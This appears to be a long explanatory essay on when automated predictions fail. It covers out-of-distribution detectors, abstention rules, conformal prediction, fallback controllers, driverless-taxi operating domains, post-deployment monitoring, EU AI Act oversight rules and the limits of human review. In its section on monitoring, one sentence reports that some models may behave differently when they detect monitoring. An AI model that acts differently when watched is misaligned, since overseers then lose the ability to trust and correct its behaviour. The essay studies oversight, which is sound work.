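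The formulas can be very crude. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that giving every factor the same weight often works well. In one example, how often a couple made love minus how often they argued was a good predictor of whether they were happy. A formula is also consistent, while an expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

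Courts are a hard case for Weizenbaum's position, because he specifically objected to computers as judges. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues studied which defendants New York judges released before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 percent without more crime. These estimates come from simulations, and judges may properly consider things that the algorithm ignores. But if the real reductions were even half as large, a ban on algorithms would keep many people in jail unnecessarily. Weizenbaum could still argue that a defendant is owed a human judge, but he would have to justify jailing those people.

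Meehl also described the kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. If a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Friday nights, someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should still ignore the prediction. Such facts fall outside a formula's assumptions, but people often recognise them immediately.

Experts see too many reasons to overrule a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, report that experts who could overrule a formula usually did worse than if they had always followed it. This is a good reason to limit overruling in familiar conditions, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because most of the studies tested formulas on people much like those whose records researchers had used to build them.

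## Methods that let a system recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to act

Someone who knows about the professor's broken leg can ignore Meehl's formula, but the formula cannot take the leg into account. Engineers try to fill this gap with a detector, a program that scores how unusual each input looks and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain and leave the case to a person or a simpler program. The proofs about detection established that no detector can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input, so each method works only for inputs that are unusual in a particular way.

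### Four ways to score an input

An image classifier computes a score *s* for each category, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For category *k*,

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this method as a starting point for better ones and warned that the probability alone is a misleading guide to confidence.

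This detector works only if the network divides its probability between categories when an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that familiar inputs can have the same effect. Given a photograph of a desk with a lamp on it, a network may divide the probability between "desk" and "lamp", although both are familiar. When they compared ordinary ImageNet pictures of this kind with pictures from new categories, the detectors' AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, was only about 0.6. The opposite failure also occurred, with networks as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belonged to none of their categories, as about familiar pictures.

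Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards their overall level. With two categories, scores of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3 percent, and so do scores of 2 and −3. The energy score keeps the level:

energy = −ln(exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

An energy-based detector combines a classifier's raw scores for all classes into a single number, called energy, which falls as the scores rise. Familiar inputs tend to produce higher scores and therefore lower energy, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The detector misses unfamiliar inputs that produce high scores, which can happen far from the training data, where a ReLU network's scores may grow without limit.

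A third approach measures distance from the training data. It uses the network's internal features, the numbers that the network computes just before the category scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category:

*D*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all categories *c*, of (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

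Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features for input *x*, *μ*_c is the average list for category *c*, and Σ measures how much the features vary within categories. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in features that usually vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average in only the first feature has a distance of 25, while one 5 units away in only the second has a distance of 0.25.

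A distance score can identify an unfamiliar input only if the network's features capture what makes that input different, and training does not require the network to learn such features. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two groups largely overlapped, and the distance score had an AUC of 0.537. Even when useful features exist, many irrelevant ones can hide the difference. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar pictures to choose those features, and the best choice for one kind of picture made the detector worse at finding others.

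The last approach compares several models. Their combined uncertainty has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 bits for a completely certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two categories. If two models both give "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each, their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it ordinary uncertainty and none of it disagreement. If one model is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average still has 1 bit of entropy, but all of it comes from disagreement. A detector that flags only disagreement would therefore accept an ambiguous but familiar picture.

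Disagreement among models can reveal an unfamiliar input if the training data settle the answer for familiar inputs and leave it open for unfamiliar ones. But models that learned the same shortcut can agree on a wrong answer, as several copies of the cracked-bolt program could if they all relied on the colour of the tray. Li and colleagues add that more training data narrows the range of plausible models, so the models disagree less even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training data grew. However, they varied only the last layer of one network and approximated the range of plausible weights, so the effect may be weaker among large networks trained separately.

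### Accuracy and detection

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) tested an assumption many researchers had made, that a more accurate classifier would also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It evaluated 21 detectors on 56 networks. All the networks used the ResNet-50 design and were trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. The eight sets of unfamiliar pictures ranged from near relatives of ImageNet's categories to handwritten digits.

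Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2 percent, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly (correlation −0.08). Across all the networks, accuracy and detection had almost no rank correlation (0.04). The decline is too weak to be much of a reason to avoid accurate networks. However, the results are a good reason not to treat accuracy as evidence that a network detects unfamiliar inputs well, even though accuracy on familiar pictures often predicts accuracy on shifted ones.

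Training methods that raise accuracy can disturb the patterns that detectors use. For example, some methods that blend pictures together or discourage extreme confidence make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more similar. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the standard network, probably because their inventors had developed them on it. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21 percent of the variation in results, more than the choice of network or detector did separately.

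Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors were just finding pictures that were hard to classify. The highest-probability score had an AUC of 0.91 when they compared unfamiliar pictures with familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, but only 0.68 when they used familiar ones it had misclassified. A method called GRAM, which checks whether features in many layers occur together in the usual patterns, had an AUC of 0.90 in both cases. GRAM is therefore better at finding unfamiliar inputs but no help in finding errors on familiar ones, so a system that must do both would have to combine two scores.

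No detector was best for every network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already found in *OpenOOD v1.5* that none of 40 methods was best across four benchmarks. An engineer therefore has to test a detector on the network that will use it, and the test can cover only the unfamiliar inputs that someone thought to collect.

### Results on large benchmarks

An AUC summarises a detector's performance across every possible threshold, but a working system uses only one. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar inputs it accepts. The table gives results for the best detector in two recent studies.

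| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | Plants | 1.2 |
| ImageNet categories | NINCO, a hand-checked set of other categories | 16.9 |
| ImageNet categories | Wrongly labelled pictures from ImageNet itself | 65.0 |
| Foods on a sorting machine | Unrelated photographs | 0.0 |
| Foods on a sorting machine | Objects that are not food | 19.8 |
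| Foods on a sorting machine | Other foods | 35.7 |

The first three rows come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on a strong network and reported the best one for each set. A user who must choose a detector beforehand may do worse. The paper's new test has 655 pictures that ImageNet's original checkers had put in a category by mistake. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, under the label "electric ray". These pictures are unusually hard because they had already misled people.

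The same study suggests that the networks often have the information they need. Some models compare a picture with written names, so the researchers could add names of things outside ImageNet's categories and flag pictures that matched those names better than ImageNet's. The best model still accepted about 51 percent of the unfamiliar pictures when a language model suggested the added names, and 6 percent when the correct names were used. But a designer who could list the unfamiliar things in advance would have much less need for a detector.

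The other three rows come from *ICONIC-444* (2026), for which Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger photographed more than three million objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. GRAM, the best of 22 detectors, never accepted a photograph of something unrelated, such as a landscape. But on one network trained to recognise almonds, it accepted 91 percent of wood pellets and 58 percent of cigarette butts. Discarding 5 percent of good food, as these tests allowed, is too wasteful for most factories. When the team allowed only 1 percent, GRAM accepted 55 percent of the other foods, although its AUC for them was a respectable 0.88.

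Detectors do even worse on some scientific data. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. It held back groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals to serve as unfamiliar inputs, giving 264 combinations of task, network and group. The average AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Declining to predict for the materials that looked most unusual still removed some bad predictions. On a scale where random abstention scores zero and a perfect ranking scores 100 percent, this approach scored at most 37 percent.

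In 111 of the 264 combinations, however, the networks were no less accurate on the held-back materials. Failing to flag those materials did no harm, and flagging them would have led users to discard good predictions. Users need to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only sometimes a sign of that.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Even a detector much better than these can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, or 1.9 percent, would be correct.

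In general, if a share *u* of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share *h* of these and a share *f* of the familiar ones, then

share of alerts that are right = *uh* / (*uh* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent for half of the alerts to be right. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also misses more unfamiliar inputs. If the detector matched GRAM's results for other foods at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would catch 45 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alert in 23 would be right.

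Such a detector can still be useful. In the first example, a flagged input is about 19 times as likely to be unfamiliar as an average input, and only 5 unfamiliar inputs go undetected. A quick automatic check may handle the 5,090 alerts easily, but a person spending a minute on each would need about 85 hours.

Unfamiliar inputs often arrive together, for example when a camera gets dirty or snow starts to fall. If half of the inputs are unfamiliar, 95 percent of the same detector's alerts are right. A sudden rise in alerts can therefore be good evidence of a shift even when a single alert is not.

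### When to abstain

The engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should refuse to answer. Let an error cost 1 and abstaining cost *c*. If the machine's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is cheaper when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, so the machine should answer only if

*p* > 1 − *c*

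For example, if a misread address costs a postal service £1 and a clerk can read it for 10p, *c* is 0.1 and the machine should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. (The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models rests on the same calculation.)

Chow's rule gives the lowest average cost if *p* is the real chance of being right, but on unfamiliar inputs *p* often isn't. Suppose the machine is given addresses in an alphabet that is new to it and reports 99 percent confidence, but is right only 20 percent of the time. It answers, at an average cost of 80 pence, when a clerk would have cost 10 pence. Raising the threshold to 98 percent would send many more familiar addresses to the clerk, and the machine would still answer for those in the new alphabet.

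A detector can help correct the confidence figure. Suppose the machine is right on 99 percent of familiar addresses and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, and an address has a probability *u* of being unfamiliar. The chance of a right answer is then 0.99(1 − *u*) + 0.2*u*, which falls below 90 percent once *u* exceeds about 11 percent. An alert from the detector in the base-rate example raises *u* to only 1.9 percent. The chance of a right answer is still 97.5 percent, so the machine should answer despite the alert.

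Abstaining on every alert would be worthwhile only if an error were more than about 40 times as bad as an abstention. That ratio is plausible for a wrong drug dose but less so for a misrouted letter. The calculation assumes that familiar addresses that trigger an alert are no harder for the machine than other familiar addresses. It also requires an estimate of how well the machine performs on inputs nobody has collected.

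### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. It can be added to any classifier without retraining, and it doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be well calibrated.

Suppose engineers want a classifier to produce a set of answers that includes the right one at least 90 percent of the time. They take 99 calibration cases, which the classifier did not train on, and give each a misfit score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. They take the 90th smallest score, say 0.7, as the cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every answer with a misfit score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "fox" 0.1, the set is cat and dog. The system could answer when the set has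 exactly one member and abstain otherwise.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets are larger.

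The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the cases would be just as likely in any other order. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) note in *TrustMix* that exchangeability may not hold after a distribution shift. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar animal a 99 percent probability of being a cat, the set contains only "cat", as it would for an easy picture of a cat. The guarantee also does not cover each kind of case separately, so the 10 percent of misses could include every picture taken in snow.

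One of the versions developed for changing conditions gives more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. Like importance weighting for error rates, it needs some old cases of each kind and can fail under concept shift.

Another version, adaptive conformal inference, learns from its misses. It replaces the fixed 10 percent with a working miss rate *a*, which it updates after each case:

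new *a* = old *a* + *g* × (0.1 − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and *g* sets the speed of adjustment. If *g* is 0.01, a miss lowers *a* by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over a long period the miss rate settles near 10 percent, whatever the shift. If *a* starts at 0.1, a dozen misses in a row are enough to make the program include every answer on its list.

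This protection starts only after some misses, and only if the right answers arrive quickly. A forecaster of electricity demand gets them within a day, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis. It also controls only the average miss rate, which means long runs of very large prediction sets can offset a cluster of misses.

### What happens after an alert

A detector prevents harm only if something better than the original system can take over. A person may have knowledge that the system lacks, but needs enough time and information to use it. Uber's software detected the danger in Tempe too late for a useful handover, and Waymo's remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus. Refusing to answer can also place a burden on someone else, as it did on patients in Thailand whose photographs Google's system rejected.

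When there is no time for a person to intervene, a simpler program can take over. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine to safety.

For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second that can slow by 5 metres a second every second needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If switching from the complex controller to braking takes a tenth of a second, the monitor must act at least 42 metres from an obstacle. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle or check whether the complex controller has encountered one like it before. This avoids the hardest part of detection, which is judging whether an input is unusual, because the monitor only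 checks whether the machine is close to danger.

The simple controller has design assumptions of its own. On ice that lets the vehicle slow by only 1 metre per second each second, the vehicle needs 200 metres to stop, and a proof based on dry roads would not apply. The method also needs a safe state that the machine can reach. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a freeway lane may not be safe, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

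TrustMix, which Ziomek and colleagues published in November 2026, replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. It mixes the network's prediction with a default that the designers choose:

prediction = *T* × (network's prediction) + (1 − *T*) × (default)

A small extra network sets the weight *T*, which lies between 0 and 1, from the input's Mahalanobis distance. The network's design guarantees that *T* never rises with distance and approaches zero as the distance grows without limit. The result therefore approaches the default for inputs very far from the training data.

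Suppose a network predicts that a ship's engine will deliver 300 units of power, with a standard deviation of 10, and the default prediction is 100, with a standard deviation of 40. If *T*, the weight on the network's prediction, is 0.25, the mixed prediction is 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 100 = 150. Its variance is the weighted average of the two variances (1,225) plus *T*(1 − *T*) times the squared gap between the predictions (7,500). The total is 8,725, which gives a standard deviation of about 93. Most of the variance comes from the gap between the two predictions.

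TrustMix uses ordinary validation cases, some more unusual than others, to learn how quickly to reduce *T*, and needs no unfamiliar examples. Ziomek and colleagues tested it on tasks that included weather forecasting and estimating age from damaged photographs of faces. On the faces, its median penalty for giving the true answer a low probability was 1.57, compared with 8.36 for the original network and 2.12 for the best alternative. On badly damaged pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it lowered one network's calibration error from 29 to 19 percentage points, which still left the network's confidence far from trustworthy.

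TrustMix depends on distance being a sign of error. The rank correlation between the two was positive in every test but ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. A dog that looks like a cat to the network would have a small distance, so TrustMix would leave the wrong answer almost unchanged. Unless the designers supply another default, TrustMix uses the average and spread of the network's predictions on the training data. That may be sensible for a weather forecast but dangerous for a drug dose, since an average adult dose could harm a small child.

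### Broader training data

Engineers can also train the system on more varied data, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. This often works well, as it did for web-trained models tested on strange distortions. It can also improve detection, because a network trained on more kinds of things learns more features that distinguish them. But progress on hard cases is slow. Li and colleagues found that even a very large model trained on internet pictures lacked the features to separate some new categories from ImageNet's.

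Training on more data reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't by itself identify those that remain. If broader training cuts their share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the detector from the base-rate example would catch between 9 and 10 unfamiliar inputs out of 100,000 and still raise about 5,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 500 would be right, which would make alerts easier to ignore even though the system is safer overall.

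Some engineers try to teach a system to recognise unfamiliar inputs by adding examples of them to the training data under an extra label, such as "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "none of these" examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A related method trains a network to give low-confidence predictions for a large collection of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection on most tests of new categories but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar objects.

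The two aims can therefore conflict, and the better choice depends on how the inputs have changed. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a network that still reads the pictures correctly is more useful than one that flags them all. If a picture shows a disease that is not among the network's possible answers, the network cannot answer correctly and should abstain.

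## Limits on use, monitoring and human oversight

An operator can avoid some unfamiliar inputs, without having to detect them, by deciding beforehand where and when a system may run. A driverless taxi restricted to Phoenix will rarely encounter snow, so it will rarely need to recognise it. The places, speeds, weather and users specified for a system make up its operational design domain.

### A driverless taxi's list of conditions

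Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to a California regulator, sets out the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The last column of the table gives a plausible way to check each condition.

| Condition | What the domain includes | How a car or its operator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Marked areas of Northern and Southern California | Compare the car's position with a map |
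| Road | All types, including freeways, rural roads and car parks | Look up the road on the map |
| Speed | All speed limits | No check needed |
| Time | Day and night | No check needed |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips when snow or ice widely covers the road | Use forecasts, cameras and other sensors |

Suppose a passenger in Sacramento asks a self-driving car for a ride to a mountain cabin. The software can easily check whether the cabin is outside the marked area and refuse the trip if it is. But if the cabin is inside the area and snow starts to fall on the way, the car must estimate from its sensors how much of the road the snow covers, and it can get this wrong, just as an image classifier can.

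When a Waymo car meets conditions outside its domain, the software is supposed to bring it to a *minimal risk condition*. California's regulations define this as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle enters when its driving system fails or when a human driver doesn't take over on request. It often means pulling over at a place the software selects using the car's map and sensors.

Pulling over can be the wrong response. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Stopping in the road can also cause trouble. During a power cut in the city in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets at dark traffic lights because they were sending confirmation requests to remote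 workers faster than the workers could reply.

A list of permitted conditions also can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of. Waymo's list for California allowed driving in all rain. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in Texas entered a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo narrowed the permitted conditions only after this incident. According to NHTSA's recall notice, it began changing its maps and weather controls that day to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

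A longer list of excluded conditions would not solve this. An entry such as "no unusual hazards" would cover a flood, but the car would then have to recognise unusual hazards, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. Listing only permitted conditions also fails, because such a list describes a street by a few features, such as speed limit and weather, and a street with a sinkhole can share all of them with a street without one.

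California's rules mostly address common conditions. The California DMV asks applicants to describe "commonly occurring restricted conditions". Its draft rules (2025) would make companies certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the stated domain, and its later order requires most makers to test for 50,000 miles within that domain. That distance is enough to find frequent problems, but Waymo's school-bus citations came about once per 1.2 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had only about a 4 percent chance of producing one.

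Limits that a company enforces prevent failures. While Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes, though some passengers will travel with human drivers instead, who may crash more often. According to Sierra Daily News, California's new rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or the weather it drives in, so the agency can limit the activity that went wrong without stopping the whole service. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop driving in the conditions where they occurred.

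### Unknown hazards and safety cases

The car safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples in this table do not come from the standard.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry street at noon | A road covered in snow |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float that the car happens to avoid | A flooded road, before anyone had considered it |

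Engineers deal with a known hazard by improving the car or by excluding the situation that causes it from the car's operating domain. They search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and long drives on public roads, then treat any they find as known hazards. Some will remain undiscovered, which is acceptable under the standard if there is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

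A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough estimate of how much is still unknown:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all surprises seen

Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles and records 1,000 surprises, 40 of them the only one of their kind. About 4 percent of the next surprises will be of a new kind, or roughly one every 25,000 miles. The estimate holds only if the next miles resemble the earlier ones and somebody noticed every surprise. It also doesn't show how many of the new kinds will be dangerous.

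How much engineers gain by fixing hazards one at a time depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. If ten kinds of situation cause all of a car's serious failures, each equally often, fixing all ten prevents those failures. If 10,000 kinds cause them equally often, fixing ten prevents only a thousandth of them. It is hard to test whether the standard itself reduces crashes, because companies that follow it closely probably take more care in other ways too.

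A safety case puts the reasons for releasing a system in writing. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes it as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decides that its vehicles are safe enough to drive without a human. It usually divides a large claim into smaller ones. "The taxi is safe in Phoenix" might depend on "it stops for school buses", which might depend on 500 recorded encounters without a violation. Even then, the true violation rate could be as high as 3/500, or 0.6 percent. A critic could also ask whether any of the 500 buses had been waiting for the taxi to move. Writing the argument down makes it easier for outsiders to see which assumption to question.

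A company or government can write a safety case without making anything safer. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. A safety case is more likely to prevent failures if someone independent tries to find its flaws and has the power to delay the release.

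### Monitoring after release

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) describes the difficulties that came up.

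The most basic problem is the lack of right answers to compare with the system's output. Participants also asked whether anyone had measured normal performance, and how large a change should trigger action. One said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

Even when the right answers are available, detecting a decline in accuracy takes many cases. Suppose a program's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent. Staff would need the right answers for about 390 cases to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A clinic that confirms ten diagnoses a week would need nine months to collect that many.

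Companies may have little reason to monitor their systems. According to Rao and colleagues, customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and openness can expose a company to legal claims. Databases of AI incidents use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Reviewing conversations can invade users' privacy, and people may be unable to keep up with a fast system that has many users. Some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring.

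NIST's report collects practitioners' views, so it doesn't measure how many failures monitoring prevents. Monitoring does find failures. Koopman notes that most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses came from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras. But finding a failure reduces harm only if someone corrects it, and the dispute over the school-bus fix shows how hard it can be to confirm a correction.

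Retraining a medical program changes the product that the regulator approved. The FDA normally requires a new application for a significant change, but since December 2022, US law has let it approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will carry out and test each one, and it assesses their benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the new version only if it finds at least 90 percent of the diseased eyes in a fresh set of photographs. If the new version meets that threshold, the maker can release it without another application.

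Such a plan can stop a bad update if its test is strict, but it covers only foreseen changes to the program, not a distribution shift among the patients. The most direct benefit of the plans is that makers can release improvements sooner. Finding out whether patients suffer fewer errors as a result would require comparing error rates before and after the updates.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess credit. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle laws. Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

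Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, for example through a backup. Its instructions must state its accuracy. If its makers let it keep learning in use, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort what it learns.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according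 to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Other parts of the Act do apply in December 2026. It bans some uses of AI. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists bans that began on 2 December on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. There can be no record yet of whether Articles 14 and 15 reduce failures. The requirement to be aware of automation bias looks weak, because telling students to verify every prompt hardly helped in the flight experiments.

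### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues, based on the evidence, that people cannot provide the oversight they require. The policies assume that people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes, which the experiments on overreliance give good reason to doubt. Green expects better training and design to help only to a limited extent. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets its maker and the agency using it avoid responsibility.

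He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Some decisions would stay entirely with people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for overpaid welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019, spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debts, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), many processed them without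 proper review because targets rewarded volume. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have had to justify the averaging before it sent out any letters.

Defenders of human oversight reply that such cases arise when institutions set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if they have the power to intervene, the knowledge they need, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The EDPS adopts similar criteria and adds decent working conditions, enough time for review, and freedom to override the system without fear of punishment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says employers should also design the work so that overseers stay motivated.

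These conditions would have helped the Robodebt staff, but listing them does not show how often employers can meet them. When a system fails silently, even an overseer with ample time and authority may lack the knowledge they need. The EDPS also describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from a biased one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

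Lack of time is another common problem. In Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green says that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Suppose a reviewer has 240 cases in an eight-hour day, or two minutes for each, but a proper check takes 15 minutes. The reviewer can check only 32 cases properly and, if they choose these at random, will find at most about 13 percent of the errors. But after about 12 working days, they will have checked enough cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 percent. So one careful reviewer may be more useful for measuring how often a system fails than for catching each failure.

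Green and the defenders could settle part of their disagreement by testing overseers. Airport security services already add false images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and record how many the screeners find. An agency could likewise add made-up cases containing known errors to its reviewers' work. If reviewers missed most of these errors, they would be providing little real oversight.

### Slower decisions, manual work and tasks left to people

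Some proposals give up part of the speed or convenience of automation. Slowing a system down, for example, gives people or other safeguards time to respond. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because of automated trading. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then steadied and began to recover. Although this is only one event, it is good evidence that a short pause can help.

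Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading after steep falls, then suspended it within a week because it seemed to make investors sell sooner, before a halt could stop them. Pausing also doesn't help when a system must act immediately, as when a car is about to hit someone.

Another proposal is to keep a manual method ready in case the automation fails. A method that is written down but never practised would probably prevent very few accidents. As Bainbridge argued, people need regular practice, and they also have to practise the right things. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well, even with little practice. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and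 recognising a failed instrument. The study supports regular practice, but it doesn't show how many accidents practice prevents.

Leaving a task to people removes the system's failures but brings back human ones. When the pandemic led the government to cancel school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. According to the EDPS, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. After protests, the government let students have their teachers' grades instead. The share of A-level grades at A or A* then rose to about 38 percent, from about 25 percent the year before, so the teachers' predictions were probably too generous. Weizenbaum would have left some decisions to people however well computers made them, but anyone who does so for the sake of accuracy has to show that people make fewer or less harmful mistakes.
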